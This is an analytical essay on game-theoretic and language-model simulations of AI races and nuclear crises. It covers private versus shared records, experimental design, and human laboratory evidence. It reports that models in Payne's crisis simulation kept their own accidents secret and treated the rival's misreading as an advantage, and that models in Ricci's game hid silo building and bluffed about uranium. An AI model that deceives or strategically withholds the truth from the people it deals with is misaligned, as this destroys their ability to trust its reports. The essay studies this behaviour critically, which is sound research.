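Evolutionary models give players moves and strategies but still very little to remember. The best-known family for AI begins with *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Pairs of developers from a population race to complete a series of steps, and more successful strategies spread because others copy them. In each round a developer is either safe or unsafe. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor s but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. The chance of a setback is p_r for a developer that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe some of the time.

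Each round also pays a benefit b, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed, and safe developers pay a cost c. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoff formulas in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) give:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The winner also gets a large prize. In a short race the prize matters far more than the payoffs in the table. Two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p_r. They would therefore both be better off safe if s(1 − p_r) is less than 1, which means

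p_r > 1 − 1/s.

With s at 1.5, this is a risk above 33%. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe strategies spread only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the population becomes unsafe even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

The model by Han and colleagues includes detection of unsafe behaviour but no private record. Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or tit-for-tat. In each round, an unsafe developer may be "found out", but this affects only its payoff. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains the penalty as customers rejecting a product whose maker has ignored safety. A tit-for-tat developer always sees its rival's last move correctly, and responds to an unsafe move whether or not the public finds out about it.

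Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a version of tit-for-tat that starts unsafe. A player with strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are the strategies' average payoffs and β is how strongly players respond to the difference. Always unsafe is the most common strategy when the maximum setback risk is 10%, the new strategy when it is 60%, and ordinary tit-for-tat when it is 90%. By the figures that Pham and colleagues give for this model, unsafe moves fall from 98.0% at the middle risk to 1.9% at the highest.

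That last result depends on accurate observation. Suppose two ordinary tit-for-tat players each misread 5% of safe moves as unsafe and never make the opposite mistake. The chance that a player is still safe in round t is 0.95^(t − 1). Over nine rounds, the average length of the race in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, about 18% of all moves would be unsafe, and 34% of those in the last round. This calculation holds the strategies fixed. To find out which strategies would survive such errors, a researcher would have to add them to the simulation and run the evolution again.

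### Isolating the effect of private records

Suppose a researcher gives two players, North and South, private logs, and the players end up in conflict. The logs may not have caused the conflict, since the players might have fought with perfect information too. To find out, the researcher can run the same game under three observation rules, with each player always knowing its own moves.

| Condition | What the players see of each other's moves | What changes from the row above |
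|---|---|---|
| Full record | Both see correct reports of every move. | |
| Shared, noisy record | Both see the same reports, some of them wrong. | The reports contain errors. |
| Private records | The reports and errors are the same, but each side sees only those about its rival. | Neither side knows what the other saw. |

South receives the same reports about North in the second and third conditions. The only difference is whether North can read them too, so a difference in outcomes measures the effect of misunderstanding separately from that of error.

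The researcher should test this with simple rule-following players before using language models, because theory predicts some of the results. With the peaceful players from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's trap, 10% initial mistrust and a 5% error rate, about 5% of pairs should fall into permanent conflict when records are private, and none should under the other two rules. A program that gives a different answer probably contains a mistake.

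The three runs should also have the same chance events. If a data centre fails in one run but not in another, that failure could explain why their outcomes differ. Researchers often try to do this by starting each run with the same *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates its sequence of random draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show why this fails once the runs diverge. Suppose North attacks in the private run and the referee uses an extra draw to decide whether the attack succeeds. Every later event then gets the draw meant for the one after it, and a data centre that should have failed in round 6 may keep running.

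Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "seed 17, round 6, South's data centre". The data centre then gets the same draw in every run, whatever else has happened. They also suggest a placebo test, in which the researcher adds a draw that has no effect on anything. If the results change, the draws are not properly matched. Some events, such as an attack that happens only in the private run, will still have no match in the other runs.

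Matching can save a great deal of computing. For M pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

(variance in condition A + variance in condition B − 2 × covariance) / M.

If each variance is 100 and the correlation between paired runs is 0.9, the variance of their difference falls from 200 to 20, and a tenth as many runs give the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports reductions of more than tenfold in some health models. The reduction may be smaller with language models, whose replies can vary even when the prompt is the same.

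Pham and colleagues treat the whole race as the main unit of analysis, because each decision in a race depends on earlier ones. A hundred races of 20 moves each are therefore much closer to 100 observations than to 2,000.

### Recording what the players believe

Moves alone don't reveal why a conflict began. South might rush its next model because it thinks North is ruthless, because it misread North's last move, or because it simply wants to win. After each round, the researcher could therefore ask South:

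- What did North do in the last round?
- How likely is it that North will act aggressively whatever you do?
- How likely does North think it is that you will?

Researchers can compare the answers with the true log and with North's own answers to measure misperception, mistrust and misunderstanding separately. *AI Arms and Influence* does part of this by recording each model's forecast of its rival beside the rival's actual move. But asking the questions can change the game. Pham and colleagues cite work in which a model coordinated better when it had to predict its rival's move before choosing its own. It is safer to question a copy of the player and leave the answers out of the original's log.

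*InfoChess*, a game designed by Murphy (2026), offers a way to practise measuring beliefs about hidden facts. Two players on a chessboard each try to work out where the other's king is. There are no captures. Every piece moves one square at a time and reveals the squares around it. Rooks and bishops also reveal squares along lines, and pawns block the opponent's view. On each of 25 turns, a player moves a piece, moves its king, and then assigns probabilities totalling 100% to the squares where the rival king might be. The player's score is the probability it gave to the correct square.

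Murphy measures how unsure a player is separately from how wrong it is. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. A player that considers 16 squares equally likely has an entropy of 4 bits, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0. *Cross-entropy* measures how surprised the player would be, on average, to learn the truth.

The same measures would work for North and South. Suppose South is peaceful, but North believes there is a 92% chance that South is aggressive. North's entropy is only 0.4 bits, but its surprise on learning the truth would be 3.6 bits. At 50%, both figures would be 1 bit. A simulation that recorded only entropy would therefore miss the most dangerous mistakes, in which a player is confident and wrong.

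The game's scoring rule is less suitable for this purpose. A player that thinks one square has a 60% chance and another has a 40% chance expects to score 0.52 by reporting this honestly, but 0.60 by putting 100% on the more likely square. Murphy chose the rule to make the game easier for people. A researcher who wants honest reports should use a logarithmic score, which rewards players for reporting what they think.

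Murphy's simulated players did better when they had a learned model of where the rival king was likely to be. They also held down the rival's score when they predicted which squares the rival could see and kept their own king off them. North fails to make this kind of prediction when it tightens its security. But InfoChess players have nothing to gain from peace, so the game can test how well players handle hidden information, but not whether private records lead them into conflict.

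### When players know too much

The simplest fault is a leak, in which a hidden fact reaches a player that shouldn't have it. Even a small detail can be enough, such as a gap in numbering. If North's log numbers its entries 1, 2, 3 and 5, North can tell that it missed an event.

Language models can also leak private information through formatting errors. In the negotiation game examined by *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), each model writes a private plan and a public answer in one reply, separated by tags. If a model gets the tags wrong, the program can send parts of its plan to every other player. A referee should instead reject any reply in which it can't clearly separate the plan from the answer.

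*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) shows that a careful design can work at scale. Its filter let no hidden role through in 11,724 decisions across 200 nine-player games. Researchers can also test for leaks directly by running the game twice and changing only a hidden fact, such as whether South stole the weights. North's prompts should be identical, character for character, until the theft has an effect that North is supposed to see.

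Players may also give away their own secrets. In the negotiations of *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4, an old model, fully disclosed 11.0% of its private facts and partly disclosed or hinted at another 48.8% when nobody had told it which facts were sensitive. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) likewise finds that language-model players reveal too much in a game about keeping a secret. These disclosures don't break the observation rule, because talking is a move. However, the records are no longer fully private, so the researcher should log what each player has disclosed.

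A language model acting as referee can leak facts through its choice of words. If it has read the whole true log, it might tell North that "all seems quiet at the data centre", which suggests that all is not quiet. It is safer to have ordinary code select the facts each player receives, and a separate call to the language model turn only those facts into prose.

Letting one model write every part is riskier still. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of simulating social encounters, using the now outdated GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In the first, one model wrote both characters. In the second, two models played the characters and could see each other's secrets. In the third, each model had only its own character's information, and characters achieved their goals significantly less often. In bargaining, characters written by one model always reached a deal,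 and they did better than those played by two models that could see each other's secrets. A model that writes both sides of an arms race might similarly make peace look too easy.

Using the same model for both players creates a subtler problem. The two copies may interpret an ambiguous report the same way, and each can predict the other's choices from what it would do itself, an advantage real rivals don't have. Researchers can pair different models and have them swap roles, so that the results don't depend on which model plays North.

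### When players know too little

A player can also act as if it had never seen something that is in its log. Pham and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, before interpreting how it played. The model recalled the rules of the race correctly 97.4% of the time but reconstructed the current state only 37.0% of the time. If such a model ignored a peaceful move by its rival, an observer might attribute this to the private record when the model had lost track of the state. Larger models may do much better, but researchers have to check each one.

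Quizzing players on their own logs before they move tests whether they know what the logs contain. If a player makes the same mistake when given the full record, hidden information isn't the cause. A researcher who wants to study short memories, like those in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of conflict cycles, should delete old entries from the log so that it is clear exactly what each player has forgotten.

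If a formatting failure makes a player's reply unreadable and the program substitutes a default move, the rival sees an action the player didn't choose. This execution error can set off retaliation like any other, so Pham and colleagues treat the whole race as contaminated after a single such failure.

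## What have simulations with language models found?

Language models have escalated in several simulated conflicts. It is hard to tell how much of this came from missing information, because in most of the simulations the players see each other's past moves correctly. The most relevant evidence comes from a simulated nuclear crisis in which some moves happen by accident and only the side that made the move knows it was an accident.

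### A nuclear crisis with secret accidents

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran this simulation and describes it in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

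On each turn, each model assesses the situation and forecasts its rival's next move. It then signals a move and chooses its actual move, which can differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time. The side whose move is higher on the escalation ladder gains territory, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins.

After each turn, both sides see both signals and both moves, but each side's record of its rival lists only the last five turns. If a rival's nuclear-level move went far beyond its signal, the program also stores that move in a "betrayal memory", which loses about 15% of its weight each turn. After ten turns, about a fifth of the weight remains.

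Any move at 125 or higher on the ladder has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on whether the model has just rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. In an accident, the program replaces the chosen move with one up to three rungs higher. Suppose North signals and chooses the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons (175), but an accident turns this into a nuclear threat against South's forces (350). North learns that this was an accident, but South sees only that North did something much worse than it had announced.

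This is an execution error that only North knows about. North knows exactly what South saw and can guess how South will interpret it, so it has a chance to explain or step back. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's trap, the player who made the peaceful move didn't know that its rival had misread it.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%). There were 46 in total, or about 7% of all moves. The side that the scenarios cast as the aggressor had 34 of them, which Payne attributes to that side making more nuclear-level moves.

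Models were prompted to consider telling their rivals about accidents, but none ever did. Several saw an advantage in staying silent. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably", and treated this as an opportunity. Gemini planned to use a similar impression to secure the territory it had gained. Claude reasoned that its rival might see a deliberate nuclear move as part of a plan that had begun with the accident. In another game, Claude worried that an accident had revealed that it was reluctant to escalate deliberately. That worry makes little sense unless the rival could tell that it was an accident.

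The models attributed their rivals' accidents to intent. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude's signals were unreliable and that Claude had a consistent bias towards escalation. After another accident by Claude, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns and was willing to shatter international norms.

Payne calls this the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the rivals may have had good reason to blame Claude's character. Claude went further than it had signalled in 60% of its moves above 500 and 70% of those between 200 and 500. Accidents affect at most 15% of nuclear-level moves on average, so most of these surprises were probably deliberate. A rival that took an accident as deliberate would have been wrong about that move but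 right about how Claude tended to behave. The same assumption would have been less reasonable about GPT-5.2, which went well beyond its signal in only 9.9% of its moves, so accidents could easily have caused a large share of its surprises.

The program also seems to have made the mistake more likely. In Payne's illustration of the memory system, a move 105 points above its signal counts as a "major escalation". The accident in the North and South example would exceed its signal by 175 points, so it would enter South's betrayal memory under the heading "significant past deceptions". Payne describes no exception for accidents. If the program had none, it sometimes presented accidents to models as deceptions, and we can't treat the models' agreement as a bias of their own.

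### Did the secrecy cause the escalation?

Payne argues that this way of reading accidents produces spirals that neither side intended. The models did misread accidents in their written reasoning, but the program never told both sides about an accident in any game, so his evidence doesn't show whether knowing the truth would have changed their moves.

In the most extreme cases, the misreading can't have mattered. Games in the tournament reached strategic nuclear war, the top of the ladder, three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other. Both accidents came on the last turn, when the rival could no longer respond, so these games would have escalated as far even if both sides had known about the accidents at once.

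Elsewhere, simply comparing turns that followed an accident with turns that didn't wouldn't isolate the accident's effect. Accidents happen only after nuclear-level moves and are more likely when a model already rates the situation as risky, so the turns that follow them would be tense anyway. A better comparison would match cases in which a model chose the same move and gave the same risk rating, since chance alone then decides whether an accident happens. This would measure the effect of the accident but not the separate effect of secrecy, because the rival would be responding to a more harmful move as well as to its belief that the move was deliberate.

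To isolate the effect of secrecy, the program would have to announce some accidents to both sides and keep others private. The announcement should come from the program because a model that had escalated on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Both sides would also need to know the odds of an accident, since a player can't suspect one if it doesn't know accidents can happen.

The tournament was probably too small for such a test. Rivals de-escalated after about 25% of nuclear-level moves. If the program had announced half of the 46 accidents, and rivals had then de-escalated 50% of the time after those, the difference would still have been less than two standard errors. (This treats the accidents as independent, which is generous, because several could happen in one game.)

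Payne reports what the models said about their own accidents, but not how often they de-escalated after them. This would also help to know, because a contrite player, one that accepts retaliation for its mistake, can restore cooperation without having to convince anyone that the mistake was an accident.

Other causes of escalation look stronger than the accidents. Escalating gains territory under the rules, so a model that escalates may simply be trying to win. GPT-5.2 also escalated much more in games with deadlines. Its average move rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, and its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the change.

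The outcome also depended on which models played. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two games used different scenarios but the same memory system and rules about accidents.

One scenario comes closer to a test of false information. It tells a leader that its rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Gemini accepted the warning without question and reached strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a false report could cause the war it warned of. Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, then escalated gradually and won. A false alarm can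 therefore affect models very differently. But there was no version of this scenario without the alarm, so we don't know how much it contributed to Gemini's attack.

### Escalation when every move is public

Language models can escalate even when their moves aren't secret. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier for its escalation scores, simulated eight nations over 14 turns, with one model playing all eight. On each turn, a nation could send any number of messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack.

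At the end of each turn, every nation saw all the actions other than messages. Only messages could be private. A nation could send a message either to the whole world or to one recipient, in which case the six other nations didn't see it. A separate model, GPT-3.5, summarized the consequences of each turn for all the nations.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, all of which are now long out of date. All five showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even in a neutral scenario with no hostile events before the start. They tended to build up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some gave deterrence or striking first as the reason for their attacks.

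Private messages may have added to the suspicion, but we can't tell how much without a comparison in which all messages were public. The nations also started with conflicting goals, since some wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it, so they had reasons to fight even with perfect information.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. Two players choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player's best outcome is attacking a peaceful rival, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being the only one not to attack. Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but the outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. A player that fully trusted its rival would still have a reason to attack, so an attack isn't evidence of fear or mistrust.

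GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320. In the basic version, the game stopped after ten rounds, but players weren't told how long it would last. The other versions each changed one thing.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
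| Players know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Players can send public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Each player has a private log of its own past moves, messages and reasoning. These logs differ from the private histories in the theory because the players know every past move. An attack would have ended the game, so a player still in it knows that nobody has attacked. The only private entries are the players' reasoning and any messages that the rival can't read.

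Nearly all wars in the basic game began in the first round, when the private logs were empty, so the logs can't have caused many of the wars either. A spiral also can't occur in this game, because it requires at least one hostile move and a response to it, and the first hostile move ends the game.

Public messages seem to have helped, but Chupilkin's explanation, that they let players signal their intentions and return each other's restraint, is doubtful because players could read each other's messages only from the second round on. First-round wars still fell from 51 to 33 out of 80, so something other than the content of the messages must have caused this drop. Players that expected to be able to talk may have seen more value in keeping the game going, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made them think about cooperation. After the first round, there was only one war in each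 version, so there were almost no later wars for the messages to prevent.

Results differed as much between models as between versions of the game. Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never went to war in the basic game but always did when it knew that there were exactly ten rounds.

### Hidden positions and secret launches

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) hides much more from its players. Two models fight on a 13 by 7 grid under *fog of war*, so each sees only the area around its own units and buildings. Each model keeps track of the enemy buildings it has found, but not of enemy units that have moved out of sight. Neither ever sees how much uranium the other has.

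To launch a nuclear bomb, a player normally needs to have 25 units of uranium, finish a silo, and find the enemy base. Launches are secret until the end of the turn. If only one side launches, it wins, but if both launch on the same turn, both lose.

Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches. A nuclear launch decided 46 of them, or 85%. The rules changed along the way, and in the 36 matches with the most comparable rules the share was 78%. In all 46 matches decided by a launch, the loser never launched. Because launches are secret, the loser could not know that it needed to fire back, and mutual destruction would have required both sides to launch on the same turn by coincidence. Ricci had earlier described the results as a failure of deterrence but withdrew the claim.

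The final version of the game has an early-warning signal, which alerts a player that can see an enemy silo when a missile is launched from it. Only two matches used that version, and the signal never went off. Ricci suggests running more matches with a working signal to find out whether models would fire back. This would change what players know about a move while keeping the move the same, which is the kind of comparison that studying private records requires.

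The players also seem to have hidden their preparations. On turns when they built a silo, only 14% of their messages mentioned anything nuclear, and 36% were about peaceful matters such as the economy. They announced new tanks 41% of the time and attacks 22% of the time. They may have kept the silo secret on purpose or just written about something else. A program sorted the messages by keywords, so it could have missed less direct hints.

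Secrecy about uranium also allowed a successful bluff, or something close to one. In the only match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo, and offered a draw. By Ricci's account it had 24, one short of what it needed. GLM had only 11 and accepted, explaining that the threat was credible. It might have accepted even if it had known the true figure, because it was still far behind.

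Players rarely accepted other offers, agreeing to only 3 of 46 ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace proposals. They may have had reasons other than distrust to refuse. A ceasefire stops tanks but not nuclear launches, so accepting one gives the rival time to finish its bomb. Peace is worth 1 point and a win is worth 3, so a player that expects to win has a good reason to refuse peace.

Fog of war may have made the players more aggressive, but these matches can't show it because they all had fog. The scoring could also have encouraged aggression, since a player gets its best score by destroying the enemy base or making the enemy surrender. When Ricci collected the data, the prompt also contained two pieces of tactical advice, one of which was to push tanks into enemy ground. That advice may have affected how often players scouted and built tanks.

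The program rejected 295 of the 5,258 actions as illegal, and about 58% of those involved something that the player couldn't see or that wasn't there. For example, a model might attack a square that an enemy tank had already left. The players made these moves because they had wrong beliefs about the board, even though the program accurately reported everything they were allowed to see.

### Do the players know what is in their records?

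Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a simulated AI race. It recalled the rules almost perfectly but often failed to reconstruct the current state. Players didn't know how long the race would last or what their rivals were currently choosing, but they all saw the same state.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
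| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Work out the next state | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model that can't follow the state of the simulation has, in effect, an unintended faulty private record. This can hide the effect of missing information. Suppose a player attacks on 10% of turns if it knows that its rival has been peaceful, and on 40% if it doesn't. Hiding the rival's moves should then raise the attack rate by 30 percentage points. But if the player takes in the record only 37% of the time, it attacks on about 29% of turns even when it can see everything. Hiding the record then raises the rate by only 11 points, and a researcher might conclude that private records hardly matter.

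The opposite mistake is to blame the private record when the model has lost track of the state. The model is more likely to lose track if private logs are longer or harder to read than a shared record.

The 37% comes from a quiz given to one small model, and the attack rates are invented, so the example shows only how the problem works. Pham and colleagues also ran races with larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the quiz results in the table cover only Qwen, so we don't know how well the larger models tracked the state. They probably tracked it better, but Ricci's illegal moves suggest that even strong models make tracking errors when the board is complicated.

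Small changes to the prompt also affected behaviour. When the letter P stood for the safe move and Q for the unsafe one, changing the story around the race altered Qwen's behaviour in six comparisons, but it made no difference in any of them when the letters were swapped. The model failed a comprehension test for this version, getting only 12.5% of state updates right, and the letters weren't perfectly balanced across runs, so Pham and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmed. Still, it suggests that comparisons of private and shared records could be misleading, because the records will usually differ in length and wording as well as in information. A researcher could reduce this problem by replacing each hidden entry with a neutral line of similar length.

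In another test, Pham and colleagues gave players a card with the immediate consequences of each move already worked out. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, but the races with and without the card then diverged, and the share of unsafe moves over whole races rose from 52.0% to 60.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the overall rise may be due to chance. Still, a change in presentation that hardly affects the first move could make a large difference by the end of a race.

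Different models also relied on different parts of the record. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the best predictor for GPT-5-nano was how far ahead or behind it was. If these patterns reflect how the models choose, hiding the rival's moves should affect Sonnet much more than GPT-5-nano, and an average across models could conceal that difference.

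### What a direct test would need

None of these studies' main comparisons varies only who can see the record of moves. The table suggests how each study could do this.

| Study | What it compares | A comparison that would test the record |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Models, scenarios and deadlines | Tell both sides about half of the accidents. |
| *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* | Models and starting scenarios | Make every message public in half of the runs. |
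| Chupilkin | Number of players, known ending, public messages | Let the game continue after an attack, and give players reports of each other's moves that are sometimes wrong. |
| Ricci | Models | Play the same maps with both sides' uranium visible. |
| Pham and colleagues | Models, risk, personalities, group size and wording | Hide or misreport some of the rival's moves. |

The 2024 study shortened the record for GPT-4-Base, which could read less text at once than the other models. The researchers left out its list of past actions and gave it only the summaries of their consequences. They report that changes to the prompt didn't significantly alter their results. The shorter record limited what players remembered, but it applied equally to all eight nations and didn't give them different records of the same events.

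Chupilkin's version with public messages comes closest to a controlled change in the record, because the rest of the game stayed the same. But it added a way to talk and didn't change what players knew about past moves. It also shows why the timing of a conflict matters, because if most wars start before the players have any history, an experiment on their records would show almost no effect, even if records matter in a longer rivalry. A test of private records therefore needs a game in which players usually begin peacefully and can recover from a hostile move. The paired design described in the last section would then separate the effect of an error from the effect of not knowing what the rival saw.

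### What can these games show about states?

Payne sees language-model simulations as a new tool for studying strategy, comparable to the thought experiments of Schelling and of Herman Kahn, who devised the original escalation ladder. Neither had an actual nuclear war to study. Models can play thousands of crises that would be too expensive or unethical to run with people. But Payne says researchers must first find out where models reason as people do and where they don't. He accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings.

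Chupilkin makes a more modest case for simulations. He recommends them for exploring theories and suggesting hypotheses because they are cheap, other researchers can repeat them, and the players write down reasons for their moves. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming his results apply to states. He also warns that a model's stated reasons are text it produced in response to instructions and may not show why it chose a move.

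*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* similarly cautions that its results depend on how the researchers wrote the prompts and are not strong evidence of how such systems would behave in general. It also cites a 2021 study by Emery, who found that war games with more computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suggested that the computers gave too little consideration to factors that are hard to quantify, such as the moral weight of killing people.

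In Payne's tournament, 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, although no nuclear power has used nuclear weapons in a war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held back leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also considers whether human restraint is weaker than it looks, since we have only about 80 years of experience with it and have never seen it under enough pressure.

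The game's design is a simpler explanation. The rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and models in one scenario read that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Real leaders would not expect such a reward for using nuclear weapons. The rate of nuclear use is weak evidence of how strong the taboo is among people, or even among models, unless it stays high under rules that penalize nuclear use.

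Payne also responds to the criticism that Cold War profiles may have led the models to behave as they did. He points out that models with the same profiles played very differently and kept their styles when they switched sides. This is good evidence that the profiles didn't fully determine how the models played. But a shared story could still have pushed all three models towards nuclear threats, which at least one side made in every game.

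When the models behave as theory predicts, this is only weak evidence for the theory, because the theory was probably in their training data. When Gemini was told that Chupilkin's game had ten rounds, it reasoned backwards from the last round and concluded that it should attack at once, which is the standard textbook argument. In one of Payne's games, Claude described a security dilemma, in which each side mistakes defensive preparations for an attack. Payne thinks that the models' strategic skills probably come partly from books on strategy. If a model repeats Jervis's argument and acts on it, we learn that it can apply the argument, but we get little independent evidence that governments behave that way.

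## What happens when people play with hidden information?

People who play simple games for money cooperate more under private records than some theory suggests. In the closest laboratory test, they cooperated about as often when each player had their own unreliable reports as when both saw every move correctly. Players cooperate much less in role-playing games about AI races, where theft, broken promises and last-minute attacks are frequent, but the rules of those games give them many reasons to fight besides hidden information.

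### The same errors, shared or private

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, made the comparison that the language-model studies lack. They kept the game the same and changed only who saw what. Participants at New York University played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted about ten rounds on average, and players then got new partners. Each person played under one of these conditions:

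- *Accurate reports.* Both players saw each other's moves correctly.
- *Shared reports.* Each report of a move was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both reports.
- *Private reports.* The error rate was the same, but each player saw only the report about the other.

When reports were noisy, a player's score for a round depended only on its own move and the report it saw, so the player could learn nothing more from the score about the other player's move.

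| | Accurate | Shared | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after one apparent defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |

(The cooperation rates in the second and third rows are for the last four matches, when players had some experience. The last row covers players who had themselves cooperated in the round before.)

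In Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, players with private reports cooperated exactly as much over all rounds as players with accurate ones. Cooperation was 12 percentage points lower with private reports than with shared ones, which is the comparison that isolates misunderstanding. That gap isn't statistically significant, but they ran only four sessions per condition, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

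The cause of the gap is also unclear. It was already 12 points in the first round, before anyone had seen a report in that match. Players may have learned from earlier matches to be more careful with private reports, or the groups may have differed from the start. Cooperation in the shared condition may also have been unusually high. Players in it cooperated more than players with accurate reports, whereas Aoyagi and Fréchette found in an earlier experiment that adding noise to a shared record reduced cooperation.

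These figures come from a working paper. The published article, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), also reports that players cooperated in every condition and used more complex and more lenient strategies when reports were noisy.

### How players coped

At these error rates, two players who always cooperate have a 12% chance of getting through ten rounds without a false report of defection. A player who punished every apparent defection would soon ruin a good partnership. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that 51% of players with private reports used *lenient* strategies, which don't automatically punish a single bad report, compared with 33% of players with accurate reports. Strategies that return to cooperation after punishing were about equally common in the two conditions (45% and 46%).

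Always defecting was the most common strategy with private reports (27%). The second most common, at about 20%, was one that Aoyagi and colleagues call *Sum2*. The player keeps a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 after each good report and falls by 1 after each bad one, but can't go above 2 or below −2. The player cooperates as long as the score is at least 0.

Suppose North and South both use this rule and North misreads South's first move. North's score falls to −1, South's rises to 1, and North defects in round 2 while South cooperates. If there are no more errors, both scores are 0 after round 2 and both players cooperate from then on. The same private error would have left two contrite tit-for-tat players taking turns retaliating until another error interrupted the pattern. Later errors do even less harm, because a player who has recently seen two good reports in a row needs three bad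 ones in a row before it defects. The rule's weakness is that a rival who learns it can cheat. Without errors, a rival could cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, and the Sum2 player would keep cooperating.

As an earlier section explained, one way to sustain cooperation in theory is for each player to leave its rival indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This gives a prediction that the experiment can test. Defecting for one round gained a player 8 points on average, and a partner's cooperation was worth 30.4 points. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after a good report than after a bad one. Defecting lowers the chance of a good report by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate in both directions, and the match has a 90% chance of continuing. The gain and the loss balance when

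8 = r × (1 − 2ε) × 0.9 × 30.4.

So r should be 0.29 with accurate reports and 0.37 with a 10% error rate, because players have to respond more strongly to less reliable reports. Real players instead responded less strongly to them, with observed values of 0.35 for accurate reports, 0.25 for unreliable shared reports and 0.30 for unreliable private ones. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama that also found weaker responses to noisier private signals. Players were therefore probably not sustaining cooperation in the way this equilibrium describes, although it seems natural to pay less attention to an unreliable report.

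Private records were also easier for players in the laboratory to handle than they would be for two governments. After each match, players saw every move and report, including the errors. Someone who had punished an innocent partner would find out within minutes and could be more lenient with the next partner. North and South may never see each other's records, and they can't change rivals every ten rounds.

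### Accidents that only one side knows about

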